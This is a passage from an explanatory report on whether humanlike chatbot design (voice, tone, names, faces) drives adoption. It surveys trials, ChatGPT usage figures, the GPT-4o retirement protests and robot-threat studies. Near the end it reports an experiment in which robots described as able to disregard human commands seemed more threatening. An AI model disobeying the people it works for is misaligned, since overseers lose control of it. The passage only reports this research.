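Voice could matter more than a name, since it is present in every reply. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of voice run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. A total of 981 people finished the trial.

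| Version | Average minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |

People with either voice spent significantly more time than people with text. Having a voice at all accounted for about two thirds of the gap between text and the engaging voice, and the more expressive manner accounted for the rest.

The first part is hard to interpret because someone can skim a written answer in seconds but has to wait for a spoken one to finish. Voice is also convenient for people who are cooking or walking, so extra minutes don't prove that people wanted more of a humanlike chatbot. Comparing the two voices avoids this problem and gives a much smaller difference of 0.6 minutes (36 seconds) a day. Even that difference reflects both what the chatbot said and how it sounded, because the researchers' instructions affected both.

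Conversation topic affected daily use at least as much as expressive manner did. Participants who could talk about anything averaged 6.02 minutes a day, compared with 5.12 for those given personal topics and 4.92 for those given impersonal ones.

OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives further reasons for caution. Participants received $100 for completing the trial, and most aimed only for the daily minimum. People in the voice groups could also type. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so curiosity may explain some of the extra time.

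Use also varied widely between participants, from an average of about 1 minute a day to almost 28. Among the tenth who used ChatGPT most, the most common combination was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. A humanlike voice might barely change most people's habits but strongly affect a few, although the trial was too small to provide much evidence about those few.

Participants who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. A company that measures success by time spent could therefore be counting some of its unhappiest users as successes. Participants chose how long to spend, so lonelier people may have talked to the chatbot more, and the result doesn't show that the extra time caused the harm. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people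 in the text group.

Voice may also affect judgments that written cues do not. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people in the United States received answers from a simulated language model. When they heard the answers as well as reading them, they found the system more human and rated its information as more accurate. Changing "the system" to "I" in the text made information seem more accurate in only one of the contexts tested. Alex's written cues, by contrast, did not make it seem more competent. If speech makes the same information more believable, users could trust voice products more than they should. But the experiment measured ratings, and people can believe an answer without wanting to use the product more.

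"A humanlike voice" is also too broad a category to guide design. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* that companies should match the voice to the social situation instead of looking for a single voice that people generally prefer. For example, a calm voice that suits a bank's fraud warning could sound odd in a game.

### Choosing between two answers

Most people in the ten-country study said they wanted a more humanlike system. But *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found that people comparing actual answers tend to choose the less humanlike one.

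To score how humanlike a text is, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how likely the text is to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said". In simplified form:

humanlike tone = log (probability after "he said" or "she said" ÷ probability after "it said")

A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero because people usually say it, while computer code scores below zero. The scores broadly matched four annotators' judgments of whether texts sounded human.

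Cheng and colleagues then applied the score to five large datasets of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts. In all five, the preferred answers were less humanlike on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, which contains choices by about 1,500 people from 75 countries, where preferred answers were 4% less humanlike. PRISM includes many questions about values and politics, on which people may not want a machine to sound as if it has opinions. For greetings, the preferred answers were 3% more humanlike, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers found no significant differences in preference by gender, age, race or familiarity with language models.

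A gap of 4% is small, and humanlike tone may not have caused it. The competing answers often came from different models. If weaker models open with "No problem, I can help you with that!" and then answer poorly, people will reject those answers because of their quality.

In a more direct test of their own, the researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less humanlike and compared it with the original on 500 prompts, with three people judging each pair. The less humanlike version won 40% of comparisons and the original won 36%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that a company can remove humanlike language without annoying people, but weak evidence that people dislike such language.

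The judges' comments help explain the mixed result. Some liked the original because it was friendly and engaging. Others found it wordy or "too friendly", and one objected to an AI saying it was sorry when it couldn't feel anything. Some judges who chose the plainer answers may mainly have wanted shorter ones.

These choices are consistent with the stated wish for a more humanlike system if people wanted a smoother conversation rather than more phrases such as "happy to help". The tasks also differ. Someone comparing two answers side by side wants the better answer and may see pleasantries as clutter, but someone in a long conversation might miss them. Neither a stated wish nor a choice between two texts shows how often people would use the product.

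### Average effects and stated intentions

The standard older summary of this research is *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pooled data from 11,053 people in 108 separate samples. The more humanlike people found a service robot or chatbot, the more they intended to use it, with a correlation of 0.35. This means the two measures share about 12% of their variation (0.35 squared).

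That correlation is fairly strong for this field, but it is weaker evidence about design than it seems. Blut and colleagues measured how humanlike people perceived the product to be, and explicitly excluded how humanlike the company had tried to make it. Someone who enjoys a chatbot may rate it more highly on everything, including humanlikeness. The meta-analysis also combined chatbots with physical robots, whose bodies and faces have no equivalent in a text chat, and it predates ChatGPT. Finally, the researchers corrected the correlation for measurement error, which makes it larger than the correlations in the raw data.

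The results also varied a great deal, with individual studies finding positive, negative or no effects on intentions to use robots. Blut and colleagues tested 29 relationships, including links to trust and perceived intelligence, and 18 varied by more than chance would explain. The effect depended on the type of service and the robot's apparent gender, among other things, so even a precise average can be a poor guide to any particular product.

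The meta-analysis supported practical explanations more than social ones. People found humanlike robots more useful, easier to use and more intelligent, and these impressions helped explain their intention to use the robots. A sense of rapport explained much less. If that also holds for chatbots, Alex's designers made it humanlike in the wrong way to increase use, since people found Alex more human but no more intelligent or competent.

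A common worry is that people become less willing to use a machine when it is too humanlike. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (2023) describes the concern that very humanlike chatbots could provoke fear and disgust. Blut and colleagues tested whether the relationship between humanlikeness and intention to use was curved and found that it was linear. Their data may have included few machines humanlike enough to provoke fear or disgust, so the result doesn't rule out a drop in intention for extremely humanlike machines.

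Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that researchers in Singapore had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot that spoke in short, colloquial phrases and had a cartoon avatar of a friendly Singaporean woman. Participants were less inclined to use the chatbot if they saw it as more humanlike, and more inclined to use it if they found it authentic and felt that the conversation was close and reciprocal.

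The headline overstates the findings. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study could not test whether people prefer one that doesn't pretend to be human. It showed only that people's impressions and intentions were correlated. The result could also depend on what the researchers held constant. If they compared people who found Ami Chat equally authentic and sociable, the remaining differences in perceived humanlikeness might have reflected what felt like pretence. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, draws a similar distinction: "Being socially engaging is not the same as being human-like."

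That distinction could explain why this study's results differ from the positive average in the meta-analysis. A broad rating of humanlikeness can include both good conversation, which people tend to like, and imitation of a person, which some may not like. The Taiwanese results are consistent with this explanation, since people enjoyed sociable conversation most when the chatbot was plainly a machine.

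More recent meta-analyses often compare machines with people rather than more humanlike chatbots with less humanlike ones. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) describe automated agents as hybrids that give customers a sense of interacting with both something humanlike and a machine. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) found that people's practical behaviour towards artificial agents can resemble their behaviour towards other people, but that they feel less moral concern for agents than for people. People can evidently use a machine well without thinking of it as a person, so a company might not need to make its product seem much more human to increase use.

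### Whether people come back

The Singapore study and the studies in the older meta-analysis measured what people intended to do. Intentions are a reasonable first test, since people are unlikely to keep using a chatbot they dislike after five minutes. But saying "yes, I'd use it again" takes little effort, and people may say it to be polite to the researchers. To use the chatbot in daily life, they have to remember it, have a reason to open it and choose it over the alternatives.

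The freight experiment provides some longer-term evidence. After YunYou Freight adopted the humanlike speech, Xu and colleagues examined 572 drivers who had received calls before and after the change. Drivers were 6.8 percentage points more likely to respond after the change and 12.4 points more likely to show interest in a load. This suggests the hesitations didn't stop working as soon as drivers got used to them. However, no comparison group kept receiving the old calls, so better loads or a change of season could have produced some of the increase.

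In the voice trial, average daily use barely changed over the four weeks, but the researchers had asked participants for daily use and were paying them to finish. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not finish. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic ended with at least 99 people, and the average was 109. If the groups started at about the same size, no version lost many more people than the others. That is weak evidence against a large effect on continued use, and little evidence either way about a small one.

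A small effect could still matter commercially. Suppose a chatbot gains 30 new users a month and 80% of its users return each month. It will level off at 150 users, when 30 leave and 30 arrive each month. If a more humanlike design raised the return rate to 82%, the chatbot would level off at about 167 users, or 11% more.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that two-point difference at the usual 5% threshold, researchers would need about 6,000 people per version. The experiment with Alex had about 600 per version and the freight experiment fewer than 2,000. Participants would also have to be free to leave, with no payment for staying, and researchers would have to check a month later who had stayed. A company with millions of users could easily run such a test.

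## What adoption figures show about humanlike products

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the closest thing to a mass trial of conversational AI. For about ten months, software developers had been able to use similar models through OpenAI's API, a service that lets one program send requests to another. Then OpenAI put a chat window on a free website, and people who had never written code began using it. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because circumstances changed sharply without anyone planning a study.

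ChatGPT's early popularity surprised OpenAI. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users in five days.

### Four changes at once

Heaven interviewed ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," said Liam Fedus, one of the scientists. Between them, Fedus and his colleagues Jan Leike and John Schulman said the basic models were the same as before, but people could now reach them easily through a chat interface. The team had also added conversations to the training data.

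OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Lex Fridman (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He said that usability had mattered, not the underlying model, and that it came from both the interface and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers.

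So the launch changed at least four things at the same time:

| | Before, for developers | At launch, for everyone | More humanlike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Payment by usage | Free | No |
| Access | API | Website | No |
| Format | Mainly single instructions | Dialogue with follow-up questions | Partly |
| Tuning | Training to follow instructions | Extra training on conversations | Partly |

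The first two could explain much of the rapid adoption. A free website that answered one question at a time, in the tone of an encyclopedia, might also have attracted a million people in a week. OpenAI didn't launch one alongside ChatGPT, so there is no comparison group.

Conversation can help adoption by letting people correct a machine with a remark like "shorter, please" instead of rewriting the whole request. It can also make the machine feel like company. OpenAI (2022) stressed the practical side when it announced ChatGPT. It said the dialogue format let the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and challenge false premises, and its first sample conversation was about code that didn't work. The product had no human name, face or voice. Its working name was the even plainer "Chat with GPT-3.5", according to an article from The Verge that techyes (2024) republished.

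The same article contains an early hint about continued use. About 10% of a small group of testers used the chatbot every day, and two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. These two started talking to it at the beginning of their working day, which suggests they found it useful for work, although people who test a friend's product aren't typical customers.

Kara Manke of UC Berkeley attributes ChatGPT's worldwide success to its "remarkably human-like responses". She may be partly right, since people in the ten-country study noticed fluent conversation more than anything else. But the launch doesn't show whether people adopted ChatGPT because its responses sounded human or because they were easy to get and answered their questions.

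Altman has said he expected an outside developer to build a hit chatbot before OpenAI did. None did, but that period wasn't a fair test of demand for conversation, because OpenAI had long prohibited many kinds of chatbot on its API.

A chat product and an API can differ in more than their interface, even when they use the same model, because companies can adjust how the model behaves in each. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared models in ChatGPT with the same models on the API. GPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times more often in the chat product, and the API version showed nearly twice as much undesirable behaviour. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that accuracy across nine benchmarks was on average 3.4% lower in chat products. Both papers tested much later systems, so they can't show how large such differences were in 2022.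 Still, anyone comparing a chat window with an API should check what else differs.

### Growth since the launch

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures from Altman's keynote recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives two intermediate figures. For 2026, CTV News reports the February figure, The Information reports the July figure, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports the latest.

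| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | over 800 million |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million |
| Late July 2026 | nearly 1 billion |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The last figure may not be comparable with the others. OpenAI refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include people who use its other products. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 三易生活, attributes the whole number to ChatGPT. If that is right, ChatGPT gained about 200 million users in two months, after taking five months to gain the previous 100 million. That's possible, but a change in how OpenAI counts users would produce the same jump.

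ChatGPT's weekly users nearly tripled each year on average over the two years to October 2025, then grew by about half in the following year. Percentage growth usually slows once a product has hundreds of millions of users, and CTV News also mentions stronger competition. The Information reports that ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. All of this can be explained without reference to how human the product seemed.

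Google reports monthly users for its rival chatbot, Gemini, and those totals can't be compared directly with weekly counts. Someone who opens an app once in a month adds one to the monthly count but appears in only one of that month's weekly counts. Two apps with the same number of monthly users could therefore have very different weekly numbers. OpenAI says in its 2026 announcement *Accelerating the next phase of AI* that ChatGPT gets six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. But a few enthusiasts can account for many visits, so this figure doesn't measure how many people use each app.

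ChatGPT became more humanlike while its user base was growing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label the messages in about 825,000 exchanges from chat histories donated by 300 people. The share of ChatGPT's messages with humanlike language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by late 2025. The share of users' messages that treated the chatbot as if it were human hardly changed, staying between 20% and 30%.

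Comparing the first trend with the user figures cannot show that warmer language drove growth, because the models also became more capable in that period and ChatGPT gained new features. The labels are also broad. "I" in a reply counts as humanlike, and "you" or "please" in a user's message counts as treating the chatbot like a person.

The sample also can't be used to estimate retention, because Karnam and colleagues only recruited people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Anyone who tried ChatGPT, found it too chatty and left after a week could not take part.

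### Companions, voices and coding agents

Comparing the popularity of companion apps and general chatbots is an imperfect test of whether humanlike design strongly increases adoption. Companion apps are the obvious products to test because they sell a relationship with a character, and a strong effect might make the most humanlike products the most popular. But people install the two kinds of product for different reasons, so a difference in popularity would partly reflect how many people want each service.

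A companion app can close even when its users are strongly attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes earlier research on the shutdown of one such app, Soulmate. Some users spoke of a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Users of Replika, another companion app, reacted with similar grief in 2023 when the company removed erotic role play.

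Relationships with AI companions also generally formed gradually, and differently from person to person, in a 12-week study of 25 people cited by Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of a companion app's appeal. An app that a million people download and 10% keep gains as many regular users as one that 200,000 people download and half keep.

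Many people also use ChatGPT for companionship. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of participants who treated it as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Companionship still made up only about 9% of the average participant's exchanges in mid-2025. The share across the whole dataset was higher, at 14.2%, probably because heavy users had more of these conversations.

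People seem more likely to treat ChatGPT as a companion when they use audio. They did so in 35.2% of exchanges that used audio and 13.7% of the rest. A voice may encourage people to be sociable, but people who already want company may also choose to talk instead of type. An expressive voice had a small effect in the four-week randomised trial, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing this gap to voice.

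The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 raises the same difficulty. Wu cites estimates from the analytics company Appfigures that ChatGPT's net revenue from mobile apps rose 22% on the day of the announcement. That revenue totaled $20.3 million for the month, a record at the time. But GPT-4o was a new flagship model that could handle images and sound as well as text, so customers had several reasons to pay.

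Coding agents are at the other end of the range. They write and edit software, often with little small talk. In early 2026, OpenAI's agent Codex had just over 2 million weekly users, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million. By September, 三易生活 reports, Codex and a newer product, ChatGPT Work, together had more than 35 million. Some of that increase comes from adding a second product, but tools built for work were still growing much faster than ChatGPT in percentage terms, from a far smaller base.

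This doesn't mean that plain products grow faster, either. Fewer people write software than write emails, and a company may pay for a coding agent because it saves engineers time. The difference in design is also shrinking. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026) describes "dots", work agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Users can name a dot, change its appearance and phone it after hours to ask for a new draft. If dots become popular, the reasons will include the cloud computers that let them keep working overnight as well as their cute faces.

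AI summaries in search results are even harder to compare. People may get a summary from an ordinary search without asking for one, so a large audience partly reflects the search engine's existing reach. A fairer measure of demand would be how often people seek out summaries when they can easily turn them off.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed most users' access to the old one. People protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the protests grew again.

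Some users were attached to GPT-4o. One had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that switching models was like meeting a new person. Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment, such as friendship or grief, and in 13% they described depending on the model for work or other tasks. Around 6% of the posts included both.

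Wu's study is larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in question, sorted them. About 40% of the posts with enough text to analyse gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could have up to two:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
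| Users' rights | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

Among posts that praised GPT-4o's style or quality, 42% also mentioned trust or a relationship. This is the best evidence here that a model's manner can become a reason to keep using it, an effect that would be hard to detect in a short experiment with strangers.

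The protesters also objected to losing a choice. Lai found rights-based language in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Grief and attachment showed no clear difference of that kind. People might have been nearly as angry if OpenAI had removed a favourite writing tool with no personality. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes a similar reaction to a later retirement, in which users called the loss of that model "painful" and considered its replacement inferior.

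It is also not clear that GPT-4o's successors were less caring. Protesters called them "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that something other than empathy had changed. If it is correct, people may have missed a familiar tone or reacted to new safety measures. From September 2025, for instance, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had selected GPT-4o.

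This evidence doesn't show how many users were attached. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had at least 700 million weekly users, so fewer than one account posted for every 100,000 users. The true number of attached users is surely higher, because most people who like a product never post about it, but people who post under a protest hashtag can't represent those who didn't notice the change.

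OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 900 million weekly users, the number would be about 900,000.

The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out that free users couldn't. OpenAI had a little over 50 million subscribers in early 2026. If all the people who chose GPT-4o were among them, they made up between 0.2% and 1.8% of subscribers. They weren't necessarily attached to it, since OpenAI says some wanted it for creative work. Other people may have been attached to it but never chose it because they gave up on finding it in a menu.

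ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 700 million in August 2025 to more than 800 million in October, so removing GPT-4o as the default didn't stop growth. It may have slowed growth, but no similar group of users kept the old default, so there is nothing to compare these figures with.

A small group of users can still change a widely used product. OpenAI says that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In notes on a later model, OpenAI wrote that tone and conversational flow affect whether ChatGPT "feels helpful or frustrating". The company evidently thinks that how ChatGPT talks matters to ordinary users too, though it may care more about not annoying them than about making them attached.

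### A comparison that would identify the effect

OpenAI could run a good experiment with those warmth controls by randomly giving half of new users a warm default and the other half a plain one. Both groups would get the same model, price, features and safety rules, and would receive any update on the same day. Comparing people who choose "Friendly" with people who don't would be misleading, because people who adjust a chatbot's tone probably already use it a lot.

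Some people would change the setting, but the researchers should still count them in their original group, because dropping them would leave one group of people who like warmth and another who like plainness. With everyone kept in their original group, the comparison would measure the effect of offering a warm default, which is the decision the company has to make.

To test first trial as well, the company would have to randomise what people see before they sign up, for example by advertising a named, talking assistant to some and a plain text tool to others. Combining the two steps gives four groups:

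| | Warm default | Plain default |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanlike advertisement** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Plain advertisement** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The number of sign-ups in each row would show which advertisement attracted more people. Comparing group 1 with group 2, and group 3 with group 4, would show which default kept more of them. Group 2 would be especially interesting because its members would expect something humanlike and get something plain, much like the people who saw Xiao-Luo's human face and then had a mechanical conversation.

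The company would need to follow everyone for at least six months, including those who left, and record each week whether they had used the product. Minutes of use would be a useful second measure but a bad substitute for this record. Because people recommend chatbots to their friends, it would be better to assign versions by city than by person. Otherwise someone with the warm version could persuade a friend to sign up, and if the friend was given the plain version, the sign-up would be wrongly attributed to that version.

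## When humanlike machines feel threatening

Humanlike design can put people off. Tsai and Chuan, for example, found that giving a drinks company's chatbot a human name and face made it seem less warm. But people can dislike a chatbot without expecting AI to harm society. Psychologists have studied three kinds of discomfort with humanlike machines, mostly robots, and some kinds are more relevant to public alarm than others.

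The uncanny valley is unease at something that seems almost human. Masahiro Mori, who proposed the idea in 1970, thought that people like a robot more the more humanlike it is, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. He thought liking then drops sharply and recovers only when people can no longer tell the robot from a human.

The concepts of identity threat and realistic threat come from research on how human groups see one another. People like their own group to be distinct, so they can feel an identity threat when outsiders resemble them too closely. They can feel a realistic threat when outsiders compete for their jobs or endanger their safety. A hotel guest who meets an android at reception might find its skin creepy, feel that it makes being human less special, and expect it to put receptionists out of work. Better artificial skin would fix the creepiness but wouldn't address the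 concern about jobs.

### What makes a robot eerie

For *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) showed 72 people 60 photographs of robots and humans. Each photograph stayed on screen for up to 12 seconds, but viewers could press a key to remove it sooner. They also rated how eerie each robot or person looked.

| Photographs | Average eeriness | Removed early |
|---|---|---|
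| Plainly mechanical robots | 2.50 | 30% |
| Robots with mismatched features | 6.09 | 46% |
| Robots that are hard to tell from humans | 3.57 | 32% |
| Ordinary people | 1.26 | 37% |
| People with bionic prostheses | 4.50 | 27% |
| People with contact lenses that turn the whole eye black | 6.05 | 48% |

When viewers removed the eeriest photographs, they often said they felt unnerved. They also removed many of the photographs of ordinary people, but mostly out of boredom.

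The mismatched robots typically had a realistic human head on a mechanical body. Viewers found them much eerier than the robots they struggled to classify, even though they mistook about a quarter of those robots for humans. Mismatched parts therefore seem to make a robot eerier than a nearly human appearance does. Chatbots with mismatched cues may also seem eerie, although the experiments in Taiwan and Japan didn't measure this.

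Strait and colleagues also asked viewers about their attitudes to robots, including robots' influence on society. None of the 48 correlations between these attitudes and viewers' reactions to the robot photographs was statistically significant. A study of 72 people can miss weak relationships, but there was no sign that the people who found robots creepiest were also the most worried about them. Eeriness may therefore be a poor measure of public alarm.

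### Machines that feel and machines that plan

In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) argue that a humanlike face can be unsettling because it suggests that a machine has feelings. They showed passers-by a 12-second video of a robot named Kaspar, filmed either from the front, showing its lifelike face, or from behind, showing its wiring. People who saw the face felt more uneasy (1.77 versus 1.32 on a five-point scale). They also thought Kaspar was more capable of feeling pain and fear, but no more capable of planning or self-control.

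The second experiment is more relevant to chatbots because the machine had no face or body. Forty-five people read about a supercomputer, in one of three versions:

| Description of the computer | Average unease (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Like a normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.22 |
| Able to plan ahead, control itself and act independently | 1.36 |
| Able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |

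People were far more uneasy about machines that seemed able to feel than about machines that seemed able to plan and act. Gray and Wegner suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might also be unnerving.

These figures may understate how unsettling agency is. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments in which people read about a new generation of robots. Robots that could plan seemed eerier than robots that were merely tools, though less eerie than robots that could feel.

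The supercomputer is also an imperfect model of a chatbot. Participants read, as a fact, that it felt fear. A user told "I'm so sorry to hear that" by a chatbot doesn't have to believe it feels sorrow, and the US adults surveyed by Colombatto and colleagues saw little capacity for feeling in ChatGPT. The choice of examples may also have mattered. A hungry, frightened computer sounds faulty, whereas self-control is reassuring. A computer that felt curiosity might have bothered people less.

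In a third experiment, a man who couldn't feel pain, pleasure or fear unnerved people more than a man who couldn't plan. People seem to be disturbed by unexpected feeling, or an unexpected lack of it, rather than by feeling itself. If so, they may become less uneasy as they get used to machines that express emotions.

All these experiments measured unease, not whether people felt threatened. Someone who learns that a machine plans better than any manager could worry about their job without finding the machine creepy.

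### Blurring the line between humans and machines

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, tested identity threat more directly. They used pictures of mechanical robots, humanoids and androids. A humanoid has a human shape but visible machinery, while an android is meant to look like a perfect copy of a person. In the first study, each of 182 Italians saw one kind of robot. In the second, 51 psychology students saw all three. Participants rated the damage that the robots might do to humans and human identity, and the students also rated how far the robots blurred the difference between humans and machines. All the ratings were on seven-point scales:

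| | Mechanical | Humanoid | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, first study | 2.19 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Damage, second study | 2.78 | 3.08 | 4.16 |
| Blurring the difference, second study | 1.73 | 2.72 | 4.47 |

The order is consistent, but concern isn't high. The midpoint of the scale was 4, so people in the first study tended to disagree that the robots would do damage, even the androids. The higher ratings in the second study may partly come from seeing the robots side by side, which invites comparison. Also, 49 of the 51 students were women, and women had given higher damage ratings than men in the first study.

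In the first study, how human the robots looked statistically accounted for the differences in perceived damage, but their apparent capacity to feel did not. Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, report similar results from three more picture studies, in which appearance explained the blurring of the line between humans and machines better than perceived mind did. This conflicts with Gray and Wegner's account only if creepiness and identity threat are the same reaction, and they don't appear to be. Both Strait and colleagues and Ferrari and colleagues used pictures of the Geminoid DK, an android modelled on a real man. Strait and colleagues grouped it with robots that are hard to tell from humans, which were only moderately eerie, while Ferrari and colleagues grouped it with the androids, which blurred the line most.

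The damage scale mixes different fears, though. One item is about the value of human existence, another is about use for evil, and a third reads "I think the robot will soon control humans", so high scores could reflect identity threat, realistic threat or both.

### Robots that outperform people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) measured the two threats separately in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*. They showed 311 US adults a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. In half the videos, the robot was the Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like its engineer. In the other half, it was NAO, a humanoid that is clearly a machine. Both robots spoke with the same recorded voice.

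The researchers also told some participants that the new generation of robots could lift weights, solve problems and play tennis and chess, and told others that the robots could outperform humans at these tasks. Participants then answered questions about robots in general, so this study is among the closest the robot literature has to a test of perceived societal risk.

| Video | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
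|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Humanoid, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Android, no comparison | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid, no comparison | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Among people who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android reported more of both threats than those who saw the humanoid. The differences were about half a standard deviation for realistic threat and slightly more for identity threat. Among people who heard no comparison, the choice of robot made no significant difference. For realistic threat, the combined effect of looks and superiority is:

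(4.88 − 4.25) − (4.33 − 4.49) = 0.79 points

Realistic threat was above the midpoint in all four groups, including people who saw NAO and heard no comparison with humans. Looking human added to the threat only when people heard that robots could outperform them. The researchers were surprised that hearing this didn't make people who saw NAO more worried.

Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that a machine that outperforms people may still seem like a tool under human control if it looks like a machine. In their account, an android that outperforms people leaves them with neither looks nor ability to set them apart. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also used only one android and one humanoid, so the android, a Geminoid, may have been more threatening for another reason, such as an unfriendly expression.

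Support for publicly funded robotics research showed the reverse pattern. Compared with the humanoid, the android reduced support by 0.73 points when participants heard that robots were superior and increased it by 0.73 points when they heard no comparison. Each difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 and 0.07), but the evidence for the reversal was stronger (p = 0.008). Making a robot look more human may therefore raise or lower public support, depending on what people hear about its abilities. A company would take more of a risk by advertising superhuman performance and a charming personality together than by advertising either alone.

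People who worried about jobs and safety (realistic threat) also tended to worry about human uniqueness, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two threats. Realistic threat was the better predictor of opposition to research.

People can also feel more threatened by robots when they hear that the robots can act independently. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed US participants a video of robots performing various tasks. Some participants were told that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group perceived more realistic threat and identity threat, and was more opposed to robotics research.

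However, the description combined independence with possible disobedience, and most people would find a disobedient robot worrying whether or not it looked human. An AI agent that works alone overnight but does exactly what its user asked falls somewhere between the two descriptions, so the experiment can't show how threatening people would find it.

### Six studies of willingness to work with AI

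Feeling threatened by humanlike machines could affect adoption if it makes people less willing to work with them. In *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, Yan (2026) reports six studies with a total of 1,128 participants in China. Each study compared people's stated willingness to work with a more humanlike AI teammate and with a less humanlike one.

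| Study | People | More humanlike version | Difference in willingness (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 278 | An AI for evaluating employees, with a human name, a job title and first-person language | −0.05 |
| 1b | 180 | A partner named Archie instead of a tool labelled HAP | 0.36 |
| 2 | 136 | Participants imagined a more humanlike robot partner | 0.40 |
| 3a | 178 | Participants imagined a more humanlike partner, then read a less threatening article | 0.68 |
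| 3b | 178 | Participants imagined a more humanlike partner, then read a more threatening article | 0.39 |
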